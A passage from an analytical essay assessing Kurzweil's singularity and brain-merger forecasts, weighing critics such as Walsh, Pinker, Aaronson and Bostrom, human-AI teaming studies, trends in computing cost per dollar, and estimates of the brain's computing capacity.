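The compact design is not enough for a merger, however, because an interface has to work with an adult brain, whose connections depend on decades of experience as well as on genes. Kurzweil himself estimates that the data describing those connections are a million times larger than the information in the genome. The genome might therefore limit how much engineers need to know to build a new mind, but not how much they need to know about the brain of a person who wants an implant.

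Kurzweil's other answer was that Allen had misread his plan. He wanted researchers to learn how each type of neuron works and how the brain's functional modules fit together, then use the same methods in AI. He did not propose to simulate a whole brain neuron by neuron without understanding it, as Hanson noted with some disappointment in Overcoming Bias' *Kurzweil Rejects Ems*. But Kurzweil's answer accepts Allen and Greaves's premise that understanding has to come first, and disputes only how soon it will come. With hindsight, his better reply was a passing remark that much of AI had already advanced without significant insight into how the brain does similar things.

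### Doubts about runaway growth

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, is a different kind of sceptic. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he rejected the runaway growth of an intelligence explosion, but still expected machines to surpass human intelligence in 30 or 40 years. That would be between 2046 and 2056, only slightly later than Kurzweil's date for the singularity.

Walsh's main objection is that being good at a task differs from being able to get better at it. Deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but the networks that recognised speech did not improve deep learning itself. Human researchers had to do that, with great effort. People also find it far easier to learn a new skill than to get better at learning, and average scores on intelligence tests rose only slowly over the twentieth century. The objection was fair to the AI of 2016, but it applies less well to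 a system whose task is AI research, and AI companies now use their own models for part of that work.

He also asks why human intelligence should be the tipping point, and whether the explosion would begin when a machine matches an average person or the cleverest person who ever lived. Believers can reply that a machine may only need to do AI research about as well as the people who now do it, rather than match human intelligence in general. Walsh allows that some such threshold may exist, but he doubts that people are necessarily clever enough to build a machine that reaches it.

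Even a machine that improves itself forever may reach only a limited level of ability. If its first redesign adds half its original ability and every later one adds half as much as the one before, its ability never more than doubles. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the author and technologist Ramez Naam derives a similar ceiling by assuming that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. If a human team builds an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team, that AI can build one 40% more intelligent than itself, which can in turn build one 19% more intelligent. If the team's intelligence is 1, the series runs 1, 2, 2.8, 3.4, 3.7 and levels off at 4.

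Naam's result depends on a hidden assumption that each designer starts afresh and has a fixed amount of time. Suppose instead that reaching intelligence I takes I² units of work in total, that each generation builds on the work of the last, and that an AI works at a rate k times its intelligence. Then:

d(I²)/dt = kI

2I × dI/dt = kI

dI/dt = k/2

This model assumes the same difficulty as Naam's and changes only how past work is treated. Intelligence then grows by the same amount every year, with no ceiling and no explosion. Since nobody has measured either the difficulty or the units of intelligence, these models can't rule out an explosion, though they do show that one isn't inevitable.

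Walsh adds that computing has mathematical limits. If solving a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ steps, a machine a thousand times faster can handle problems only about ten units larger. No machine, however fast, can solve the problems that mathematicians have proved undecidable. He acknowledges that AI programs often use approximate methods that work well in practice. People face the same limits, so these limits don't rule out a machine that is much better than people.

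If Walsh is right, the prospects for a merger improve in one respect, because without runaway self-improvement machines would pass people gradually, and engineers would have longer to develop brain interfaces while people still directed the work. His arguments weaken the third camp's case, which usually relies on rapid self-improvement, more than Kurzweil's, which extrapolates a trend.

### Processing power and intelligence

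Walsh quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote in 2008 that processing power "is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". Pinker developed the point in a June 2022 essay, which Aaronson (2022) published and argued with in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*.

Pinker defines intelligence as the use of information to attain a goal in an environment. Tactics that are clever for winning a basketball game are stupid for losing it on purpose, and they may fail under different rules. He concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. On this view, an all-purpose superintelligence makes no sense, and engineers will just keep building better gadgets.

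Aaronson offered no definition of general intelligence, but he gave a counterexample, a computer that simulates Albert Einstein's brain at a thousand times its normal speed. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in hours and general relativity a few days later. Thousands of copies, working with some equally fast colleagues from other fields, would soon dominate intellectual life, whatever one called them.

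Pinker replied that Einstein's genius did not extend to politics, and that a thousandfold gain in speed is negligible in a search through all possible theories. Aaronson objected in a comment that this misses the point of the example, because the simulated Einstein would have Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through that search as well as the extra speed.

Pinker's other reply, which is harder to dismiss, is that scientists have to wait for particle accelerators, laboratory cultures and clinical trials, and faster thinking does not speed these up. If a tenth of the time in a research project goes on experiments that nobody can shorten, thinking a thousand times faster makes the project about ten times faster. If experiments take half the time, the project goes about twice as fast. Brain interfaces need surgery and long trials on living people, so they are among the technologies that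 superhuman AI would speed up least. This is a problem for Kurzweil, who relies on such AI to deliver the interface in the 2030s.

Pinker's view of intelligence also casts doubt on how much a merger would help. Kurzweil measures the merged mind by its capacity, but on Pinker's view, extra capacity makes a person more intelligent only if somebody has organised it to do something useful.

Pinker's scepticism has held up less well as a guide to AI. In 2022 he wrote that no one was using GPT-3, the language model of the day, to answer email or write articles or legal briefs, except as a stunt. Within about a year, people were using its successors for all of these tasks. He may be right that intelligence consists of particular mechanisms, but one training method has produced a surprising number of them in a single system.

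### Possible, but centuries away

Aaronson had earlier been a sceptic too. In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), he agreed with Kurzweil that defeating death would be good and that uploading breaks no law of physics. But he doubted that any of it would happen "before 2045, or even 2300", and guessed that human-level AI would take many more centuries or millennia.

His main reason came from mathematics, where he was used to problems that are easy to state exactly but that nobody knows how to start solving. Researchers facing such a problem look for an easier question that they need to answer first. It seemed to him that many of these preliminary questions were still unanswered for goals such as building a human-level AI, and that no one at such an early stage could judge how far away those goals were. He also thought that the further away a goal is, the more likely people are to discover along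 the way that it was the wrong goal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, objected in the comments that Aaronson was treating his own ignorance of how to build AI as knowledge that it was far off. Aaronson later largely agreed. New Savanna's *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022) quotes his admission that he had "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution". He had thought it one of the stupidest ideas he had ever heard that human-level AI would emerge once computers had as many cycles as brains. In his 2023 post he said his mistake was to put the burden of proof only on people who predicted dramatic change, and to treat uncertainty as if it were a prediction that things would stay much the same.

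Kurzweil was one of the few who foresaw what happened, but Aaronson thought Kurzweil's dates were too absurdly precise to have come from a sound method. Peter Norvig, a leading AI researcher, described the same discomfort in a comment. He found some of Kurzweil's predictions wildly optimistic but conceded that many past ones had proved accurate and that Kurzweil's record was better than his own. Over time, Norvig had come to lean towards Kurzweil.

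Aaronson's retraction covers only AI. Neither nanorobotics nor uploading has produced a surprise like the one that changed his mind about machine intelligence, and his argument about unanswered prior questions still applies to both. But the lesson he drew applies to them too. Not knowing how to build a neural nanorobot is a reason to give a wide range of dates rather than to be confident in a late one.

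In 2008 he argued that unaided people could understand what superhuman machines do. Above a modest threshold, every computer can simulate every other, only more slowly. He inferred that people would not be like dogs to such machines, and could understand the machines' history by watching it in extreme slow motion. If a machine thinks ten thousand times faster than a person, that person would need about 27 years to work through one day of its thought. People could therefore understand the machine in principle, but they would be too far behind to influence what happens next.

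### The case for machines alone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2002, in a passage that Walsh quotes, that machines and humans would be roughly matched only briefly, and that humans would then "be unable to compete intellectually with artificial minds". Neither this scenario nor Good's intelligence explosion involves connecting a brain to a computer. The machines need only software and hardware, whereas a merger needs those same machines plus neuroscience, surgery or a less invasive method, and long trials. Any progress toward good enough AI therefore advances the machines-only scenario first.

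In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that brain implants would add little even if they worked. A patient with severe Parkinson's disease may accept the surgery's risks of infection, bleeding and cognitive decline, but a healthy person has little reason to. Healthy people can get most of the benefits more cheaply by using their eyes, ears and hands to work with a computer outside the body.

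The retina already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, by Bostrom's figure. Someone reading 250 words a minute, at perhaps 10 bits per word, takes in about 40 bits per second. The eye could deliver over 200,000 times as much, so the delay comes from making sense of the words. A cable into the brain would not shorten that delay unless engineers also upgraded the brain tissue that interprets them. Bostrom says this is nearly the whole brain, so the upgrade would amount to an artificial mind, and anyone who could build one would not need to put it inside a skull.

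He also doubts that people could download knowledge directly. Computers exchange files because they share standard formats, but each brain develops its own way of representing ideas, so a device would have to learn each user's code separately. For output, an implant that picked up inner speech would do for a healthy person roughly what a microphone and speech-recognition software already do.

His argument is strong against an implant that only moves words faster. It is weaker against Musk's claim that output is the bottleneck, because people can picture things that take them many minutes to describe. An implant that could transmit a mental image would do more than a microphone. But it might not be worth an operation, and it would not make the person think faster.

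### What a person adds to a stronger machine

A combined mind might beat a machine, even with a slow human part, if people contribute something that machines lack. For a time, chess was the favourite example. After losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov promoted matches in which both players could consult a computer. In a 2005 online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with the machine mattered more than the strength of either partner.

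The advantage did not last. The best chess programs are now rated roughly 800 points above the best human player. Human and program ratings are not strictly comparable, but under the standard Elo formula a gap of that size gives the weaker side about 1% of the points. In correspondence chess, where the rules allow players to use programs, the great majority of top-level games now end in draws. A person can still help by choosing what the program should analyse, but there is very little left to gain.

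Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested the idea more broadly in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, which gave 370 comparisons. The meta-analysis reports each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. On average, people with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever partner was better alone (g = −0.23). If results follow a bell curve, the second figure puts the average combination at about the 41st percentile of the better partner working alone.

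The effect of combining people and AI depended on which did better alone. When people were better, adding the AI raised performance above that of people alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance below that of the AI alone (g = −0.54). Combinations also did worse on decisions than on creating things such as text or images. Creative tasks showed a small gain, but it could have been chance, and they supplied only about a tenth of the comparisons. If machines keep improving, more tasks will fall into the group where adding a person lowered performance.

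Arithmetic shows why it gets harder for a person to help. Suppose a person answers 80% of questions correctly, the machine does better, and their errors are independent. The person then sees both answers and chooses one.

| Machine's accuracy | Questions only the machine gets right | Questions only the person gets right | How often the person must choose correctly between the two to add anything | Accuracy if the person always chooses correctly |
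|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 8% | more than 69% | 98% |
| 99% | 19.8% | 0.8% | more than 96% | 99.8% |
| 99.9% | 19.98% | 0.08% | more than 99.6% | 99.98% |

If a machine is right 90% of the time, a person can improve the result by judging fairly well between its answer and their own when they disagree. If the machine is right 99.9% of the time, a person who gets one question in five wrong without help has to choose correctly on more than 99.6% of those disagreements to improve the result. Unless people have unusually good insight into when they are right, they do best by always deferring to the machine, in which case they contribute nothing to the result.

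### Whether a closer link would change the result

Someone who expects a merger can reply that all these experiments concern a person consulting a tool, with the two exchanging finished answers through a screen. Kurzweil envisions a much closer connection, in which artificial neurons take part in a thought while the person is forming it. The two halves of a healthy brain are joined by some 200 million nerve fibres, and nobody describes one half as consulting the other. Poor teamwork between a person and a separate tool is therefore weak evidence about how a mind joined that closely to a computer would perform.

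Two medical experiments suggest how much of the problem a better link could solve. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical problems. Working alone, the language models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 35%, no better than people without them. Users often left out important details when describing the problem, and their final answers often omitted the models' correct suggestions. As the mergerists would expect, much of the models' ability was lost in the conversation. An interface that conveyed everything the user knew might recover some of it.

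Goh and colleagues (2024) found a different failure in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose cases with or without GPT-4. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors knew what information mattered, though few had much training in how to question a language model. If their remaining difficulty was knowing when to trust GPT-4 over their own judgment, a faster link to the computer would give them the same advice sooner but would not help them judge it.

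A merged mind could avoid that trouble if its biological part learned when to defer to the artificial part, as one region of a brain presumably does with another. But the better the artificial part became, the more often the biological part would have to defer, and the combination would approach the machine alone, which is a version of Bostrom's point about the artificial mind in the skull. No experiment has yet tested a link of the kind Kurzweil describes, so this reply has not been ruled out. But it needs evidence that a tightly joined brain improves a stronger machine, and so far there is none.

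People might still contribute goals, even where they contribute no skill. Pinker argues that a goal is neither intelligent nor unintelligent and has to come from outside the system that pursues it. People could play an important part by setting the goals while a far abler machine worked out how to achieve them. They would not need an implant to do this, because they can state their wishes in words. A merger would help only with wishes that they cannot put into words or that change faster than they can speak.

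## Whether computing trends can be carried forward

Kurzweil's 2005 formula for the growth of computing predicted 1.1 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second per 1,000 dollars in 2023. His own later figure for that year is about 1.3 × 10¹⁴, roughly 80 times less. Computing kept getting cheaper exponentially, but without the acceleration the formula predicted, and his 2045 date for the singularity depends on that acceleration.

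### The 2005 formula against later hardware

Kurzweil has quoted several figures for current computing power per dollar, and they don't agree. On Science Friday he claimed a 75-quadrillionfold gain, but the figures he gave, 0.000007 cps per dollar for 1939 and 135 billion for the latest machine, don't produce it. In a TED talk from the same year, transcribed by The Singju Post, he cited 130 billion for a Google computer and half a trillion for a newer Nvidia chip. Only the Nvidia figure gives a gain close to 75 quadrillionfold, so on the radio he seems to have paired the Google machine's figure with the Nvidia chip's gain. He scales the gain to the machine in Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, which uses the Nvidia figure and 75 quadrillionfold, and in Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity*, which uses the Google machine and 20 quadrillionfold.

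*Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) identifies the Google machine as the TPU v5e, an AI chip from 2023 and the last entry in the 2024 book's data table, and also finds a shortfall of two orders of magnitude. *Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* (2023) lists the chip at 393 trillion 8-bit operations per second and estimates its price at 4,730 dollars, within a range of 3,000 to 6,000. Kurzweil's figure of 130 billion operations per second per dollar is on the generous side, because it requires a price near the bottom of that range. At 4,730 dollars, the shortfall is about 130-fold. A 270-dollar AMD graphics card from the same year also falls about 130-fold short, using ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Kurzweil's later series uses 2023 dollars, but inflation doesn't account for the shortfall either, because American consumer prices less than doubled between 2000 and 2023.

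In the 2024 book Kurzweil nevertheless writes, "So we have kept on schedule for the Singularity." His evidence is that a dollar buys 11,200 times as much computing as it did when the 2005 book came out. But the formula in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* predicts about a 220,000-fold gain between 2005 and 2023. Slower growth after 2005 therefore accounts for a factor of about 20 of the shortfall. The remaining factor of four existed in 2005, when the formula was already ahead of his later data. The formula predicts the actual 2023 level for about 2017, which puts the hardware six years behind schedule after eighteen years.

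Kurzweil's plot covers more than twenty powers of ten, so a point that is 100 times too low still looks close to the line. *Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* adds the AMD card to this plot and judges it to be on trend. *Moore's Law over 125 years* (2023) claims that computing per dollar has doubled every year for 35 years, but eighteen annual doublings would have given a 262,000-fold gain since 2005, more than twenty times what Kurzweil reports.

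### What the slower pace does to the date

Computing performance per dollar rose from 0.000007 cps in 1939 to 130 billion cps in 2023, a factor of 1.9 × 10¹⁶. That is 54 doublings in 84 years, or one every 1.55 years on average. Kurzweil's calculation for the mid-2040s needs 10²⁶ cps per 1,000 dollars, another 39.5 doublings from the 2023 level. At the historical average, they would take 61 years and end in 2084.

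Current measurements are similar. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* divides the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers spent on them. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years. The table applies several doubling times to Kurzweil's 2023 figure, and only the first row uses his formula throughout.

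| Basis | Doubling time | cps per 1,000 dollars in 2045 | Year it reaches 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's 2005 formula | 11 months in 2023, then shrinking | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 2049 |
| Kurzweil's data, 2005–2023 | 16 months | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 2076 |
| Kurzweil's data, 1939–2023 | 1.55 years | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 2084 |
| Epoch AI, AI chips sold 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 2090 |

Twelve quarters is a short record, and Epoch AI's 90% interval for the doubling time runs from 1.4 to 2.3 years, which puts the last date anywhere between 2078 and 2114. Growth was also uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A longer comparison gives some support to the estimate, since Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 was at launch in 2016, which also implies a doubling time of about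 1.7 years.

Older studies found slower growth. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put the doubling time at 2.1 years for the graphics chips used in machine learning and 2.5 years for graphics chips in general. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* covered the cheapest hardware up to 2017 and found a tenfold gain every 10 to 16 years, or a doubling every three to five years. *Halfway to the Singularity* forecasts 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ cps per 1,000 dollars in 2045, which would require growth as slow as AI Impacts found, or slower. That forecast now seems too pessimistic, but even at the fastest measured rate, the computing that 1,000 dollars buys in 2045 would be about one eight-millionth of what Kurzweil's date requires.

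Higher spending can make up part of the difference, since his date depends on all the computing produced in a year. *Halfway to the Singularity* discusses an estimate by Martin Hilbert and Priscila López that once seemed to support him. They estimated that the world's total computing capacity grew 42-fold between 1986 and 1993, 81-fold in the next seven years and 130-fold in the seven after that. Epoch AI's figures show that AI hardware has recently grown even faster. Quarterly spending on AI chips rose from about 4 billion dollars at the start of 2023 to 60 billion at the end of 2025, and the performance sold per quarter rose 40-fold. Higher spending accounted for a factor of 16 in that rise, and cheaper computing for only 2.5.

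Spending can't keep rising like that for long. Buyers spent about 196 billion dollars on these chips in 2025, and two more sixteenfold increases would bring that to 50 trillion dollars a year, nearly half the world's output. With a doubling time of 1.7 years, a permanent tenfold increase in spending brings any milestone forward by less than six years.

At the slower pace, the billionfold expansion by which Kurzweil defines the singularity would come four decades later. His earlier milestone, the point at which a year's production of computers matches all living human brains, would be delayed much less. On his own figure for the brain, a trillion dollars a year would buy that much computing by about 2039.

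### What has slowed and what has not

For about thirty years chipmakers made computing both faster and cheaper by shrinking transistors. The power that a transistor uses in switching is roughly

P = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V the voltage and f the number of times it switches per second. If engineers shrink every dimension by 30%, C falls to 0.7 of its old value. They could then also lower V to 0.7 and raise f by a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43. The new power is 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43 = 0.49 of the old. The transistor also takes up 0.49 of its old area, so a square millimetre of chip produces no more heat than before, although it holds twice as many transistors and each is 43% faster.

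This pattern, called Dennard scaling after the engineer Robert Dennard, ended around 2004. At very low voltages, transistors leak too much current even when switched off, so engineers could no longer lower V. With V fixed, the same shrink halves each transistor's area but leaves its power unchanged, which doubles the heat per unit of area. Designers responded by holding clock speeds at a few billion cycles per second, where they have remained, and by putting several processors on each chip. AI Impacts' *Hardware and AI Timelines* estimates that performance per watt doubled about every 1.5 years from 1945 to 2000, but only every 2.5 years by 2015.

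Kurzweil used clock speed as evidence, but clock speeds levelled off just before *The Singularity is Near* appeared. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* lists clock speed among the many exponential trends plotted in the book's second chapter and criticises him for choosing only technologies that fitted his law. Memory per dollar, another of his plots, used to improve tenfold about every five years, but AI Impacts reports a much slower rate since 2010. On the other hand, the 2024 book reports that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by 99.997%, a 33,000-fold improvement and larger than the one in computing. Exponential trends seem common in information technology, but a particular trend can stop with little warning.

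Transistor density is still rising, though more slowly. *Progress of computing* (2023) cites several studies that attribute the slowdown in Moore's law to physical limits. The fall in cost per transistor has probably slowed more than the rise in density, because factories for the smallest features have become expensive. Some industry estimates show that the cost has hardly fallen since about 2012.

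Performance per dollar has kept growing largely because engineers now design chips for narrower purposes. Google began work on its first tensor processing unit, or TPU, in 2013. Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is multiplying grids of numbers, so the chip passes data through a 256-by-256 array of simple multipliers, each of which sends its result to the next. The array can use a number more than 100 times each time it fetches one, and it needs little of the control circuitry of an ordinary processor. According to Norm Jouppi, a Google engineer, the chip gave more than ten times the performance of its contemporaries for the same total cost, including electricity. But it could only run networks already trained on other machines.

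Designers can make that kind of gain only once. Slides by the computer scientist John Hennessy show that arithmetic circuits take up 21% of an ordinary Intel processor core and 39% of Google's second TPU, while control circuits take up 30% of the Intel core and 2% of the TPU. Even if designers could use the whole TPU for arithmetic, with no memory, they would gain only another factor of 2.6.

The speed gained by using shorter numbers has a similar limit. The TPU v5e does 197 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 393 trillion on 8-bit ones, so halving the length of the numbers about doubles the speed. Going from 32 bits to 4 multiplies the speed by about eight, but the length can then be halved only twice more before it reaches a single bit. Epoch AI avoids counting this as progress by multiplying each chip's operations by their length in bits, so its doubling time of 1.7 years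 doesn't come from shorter numbers alone.

Memory has become a bottleneck as well. In Epoch AI's earlier analysis, the arithmetic speed of chips doubled every 2.3 years, but the rate at which they could fetch data from memory doubled only every 4.1 years. After ten years at those rates, a chip calculates about 20 times faster but fetches data only about 5 times faster. Unless programs do more calculations with each number fetched, some of the extra arithmetic speed goes unused, and peak performance per dollar overstates what a buyer gets. Hennessy expects the next gains to come from packaging chips together, connecting them better and saving energy. He also lists three-dimensional chips, but with a question mark.

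### S-curves and the next technology

Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies growth curves, argues that Kurzweil has mistaken a logistic curve for an exponential one. Kurzweil answers that a new technology takes over whenever an old one levels off.

*Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* uses this argument to dismiss doubling times of two years or more. It argues that these figures describe only graphics chips, one technology on its way to levelling off, and that forecasters should use the curve that has held since 1900. From that curve it forecasts a roughly thousandfold gain in performance per dollar between 2023 and 2030, compared with tenfold if growth is exponential. Its doubling time of 0.93 years implies nearly an eightfold gain from early 2023 to the end of 2025, while the tenfold path implies a 2.5-fold gain, which is what Epoch AI measured. To reach a thousandfold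 gain by 2030, performance per dollar would now have to double about every six months.

The three-dimensional circuits that Kurzweil expected by about 2019 are also late. Manufacturers stack memory chips, and sometimes processors, but the integrated circuit, his fifth technology, still does nearly all the world's computing. A commenter under the same post points out that stacking doesn't make each transistor use less energy, so most of the transistors in a tall stack would have to stay switched off to keep it cool. The post's author replies that the trend concerns price, which mass production can lower even if the hardware stays the same. That is true, but materials and electricity still cost money.

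So far, ordinary exponential growth fits the record better than either Kurzweil's curve or Modis's. Kurzweil's data give an average doubling time of about 20 months from 1939 to 2005 and 16 months from 2005 to 2023. Growth has sped up a little, but far less than Kurzweil's 2005 formula predicted, and it shows no sign of the levelling off that Modis expected.

There must be a ceiling somewhere, however, and physics gives some idea of where. By Landauer's principle, which another part of that discussion explains, erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. At room temperature that is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A computer that ran at 10²⁶ cps and erased a single bit per calculation would therefore need at least

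10²⁶ × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 290,000 watts

At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the owner of this 1,000-dollar machine would spend its purchase price on electricity in a day and a half. A year's production of these machines, totaling 10³⁵ cps, would draw 290 terawatts, while humanity now uses about 20 from all sources. Real calculations erase many bits, so actual power use would be much higher.

Kurzweil told Science Friday that computing is still very far from its limits, and that the Earth receives 10,000 times more sunlight than people need. Both points are reasonable. Engineers might also get around Landauer's limit with reversible computing, which avoids erasing information but needs more operations and memory for the same work. The forecast for the 2040s would then depend on a kind of computer that is not yet sold.

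### The missing knee

Kurzweil writes that in the early 2020s the world entered "the sharply steepening part of the exponential curve". Modis and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter object that an exponential curve has no such part, or "knee". They are right about the mathematics. If a quantity grows as e^(kt), then s years later it equals

e^(k(t+s)) = e^(ks) × e^(kt)

so moving along the curve only multiplies every value by the same number. Someone who drew the curve up to 1980 and chose a scale to fit the page would see it turn upwards just before 1980. Someone who drew it up to 2024 would see the same turn just before 2024.

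The objection is weaker if Kurzweil means that computers have begun to overtake something that doesn't grow, such as the abilities of an unaided person. A curve can cross a fixed level at a definite date without having a knee. But finding that date requires knowing the level, and the steepness of the graph is irrelevant.

### The chart of past events

Kurzweil's broader claim, that all evolution and technology accelerate, rests partly on a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. For each milestone, he plots how long ago it happened against how long the next one took to arrive, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line, with the gaps between milestones shrinking towards zero.

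Myers objected that Kurzweil had picked many of the early evolutionary events arbitrarily. Kurzweil replied with a second chart, which uses lists of important events from 15 independent sources and shows much the same line. This is a fair answer to the charge that he chose events to suit himself.

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, pointed out in 2006 that a chart of the shrinking gaps between major historical events puts the singularity at "now" whenever someone draws it. Suppose people remember recent history in more detail, so that the events they list happened 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago, each half as long ago as the one before. The gaps are then 500, 250 and 125 years, which form a straight line ending at the present when plotted against how long ago the events happened. Someone in 1900 who remembered history the same way would have drawn the same line, ending in 1900.

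The chart's scales make this problem worse. The next milestone after any event must also lie in the past, so the gap between them can't be longer than the time since the first event. On a chart that runs from billions of years down to decades, this limit alone keeps every point on or below a diagonal and pushes the recent ones towards the bottom corner. Using fifteen lists doesn't remove the problem, because the compilers all lived at about the same time and presumably shared the same bias towards recent events. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber found a similar pattern in his own list and warned that it might be an illusion of memory.

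A better test is whether the predicted milestones arrive after the chart is drawn. Modis tried this in 2021 and reported that an exponential trend would have produced five milestones in the previous twenty years as important as the transistor, nuclear energy, the discovery of DNA's structure or the internet. He counted none. If milestones arrive at random, the chance of seeing none when five are expected is e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. But the count depends on judging recent events without hindsight. Many people would now include deep learning and CRISPR gene editing, which both belong to those twenty years. That would raise the count to two, and the chance of seeing two or fewer is 12%, which is only weak evidence against an exponential trend.

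Kurzweil calculates his date of 2045 from the price of computing, so the dispute over the chart of events matters less than its prominence suggests. If the chart is an artefact, as seems likely, he loses an argument that everything accelerates, but the date depends on whether the computing trend continues.

### The growing effort behind the trend

A steady trend can take more and more work to maintain. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured the research behind Moore's law. They divided the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. Doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Density grew at a roughly constant 35% a year throughout, so each researcher's contribution to that growth fell by about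 7% a year.

This is close to a direct test of Kurzweil's model, in which the growth rate rises in proportion to the resources that society spends on computing. Resources rose 18-fold, but the growth rate stayed constant. The measure of resources is imperfect because some of the research had goals other than density, such as saving power, but correcting for that would hardly turn constant growth into an 18-fold acceleration. If the pattern continues, keeping Moore's law going for another 43 years will take another 18-fold increase in research. Human researchers probably can't supply that. AI systems might, if they learn to design chips and the machines that make them. The number of researchers could then grow as fast as computing.

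The economist William Nordhaus looked for acceleration across the whole economy in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He argues that cheap computing can make growth explode only if it substitutes easily for the other inputs to production. If it doesn't, the parts of the economy that improve slowly come to dominate costs and slow overall growth. If it does, productivity growth should keep speeding up, and the share of income that goes to the owners of capital should rise towards 100%. He found no sign of this in most of his tests. The trends that did point towards a singularity would take roughly a century to reach it.

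American productivity growth has, if anything, slowed. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that productivity grew by 112% between 1950 and 1984 and by 73% between 1985 and 2019, so annual growth fell from about 2.2% to 1.6%. The paper also claims that growth was slower in the second of any two consecutive periods of equal length. That is too strong, because the paper itself describes a revival that began in the late 1990s, when personal computers and the internet spread. But the revival faded, and productivity rose by only 18% between 2005 and 2019, while Kurzweil's figure for computing per dollar rose more than a thousandfold.

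Kurzweil told Next Big Idea Club that the next ten years will bring 175 years of progress at today's rate. That would require the rate of progress to double about every 1.6 years, roughly the doubling time of computing per dollar. In his 2001 essay, he said the overall rate doubles every ten years, which would give only about 14 years of progress in the coming decade. He seems to have applied the pace of computer hardware to technology as a whole, and the productivity figures don't support that.

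*Progress of computing* raises the possibility that official statistics understate how far the price of computing has fallen, and therefore understate output and productivity too. The error would have to be very large, and to have grown over time, to hide an acceleration like the one Kurzweil describes. A better defence of his claim is that the figures end in 2019, before companies had AI systems that could do much office work. *Halfway to the Singularity* quotes a McKinsey forecast that AI could raise productivity growth to between 3.5% and 4% a year, which would double output per worker in about two decades. That would be faster than any productivity growth in the American record since 1950, but it would still be ordinary exponential growth.

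## How the capacity of a brain compares with that of a computer

Kurzweil's date for the singularity depends on the price of computing and the capacity of the human brain, which is much less certain. A common low estimate is 10¹⁴ operations per second, but simulating the electrical activity in every part of every neuron might take 10²², which is 100 million times as many, or about 27 doublings. If computing per dollar doubles every two years, $1,000 will buy the larger amount 53 years after it buys the smaller. If it doubles every 1.7 years, as Epoch AI measured for recent AI chips, the gap is 45 years.

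Researchers estimate a brain's computing capacity by working out how much computing would be enough to do what a brain does. They can't measure it directly, because a brain doesn't execute instructions they could count. Their estimates differ mainly because they disagree about how much of the brain's activity a computer would have to reproduce.

### Scaling up from the retina

The retina, at the back of the eye, detects edges and movement before it sends signals to the brain. Robot vision programs do a similar job, so Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, used them to put a number on nervous tissue. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each of which reports on one patch of the image, and the retina handles about ten images per second. A program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

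10⁶ detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

Foresight Institute's *Early retirement how soon* quotes a passage in which Moravec puts the brain's weight at about 1,500 grams and that of the retina's processing circuitry at 0.02 grams, which makes the brain 75,000 times heavier. Moravec rounds this up to 100,000 and arrives at 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the brain.

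Scaling by weight is the weaker step. In the 1980s Moravec scaled by the number of neurons instead and got 10¹³, as he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. In *Brain limits*, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle also counted neurons but assumed that the retina does ten times as much work. He allowed for a brain with 100 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so his estimates vary by a factor of 100, from 10¹² to 10¹⁴.

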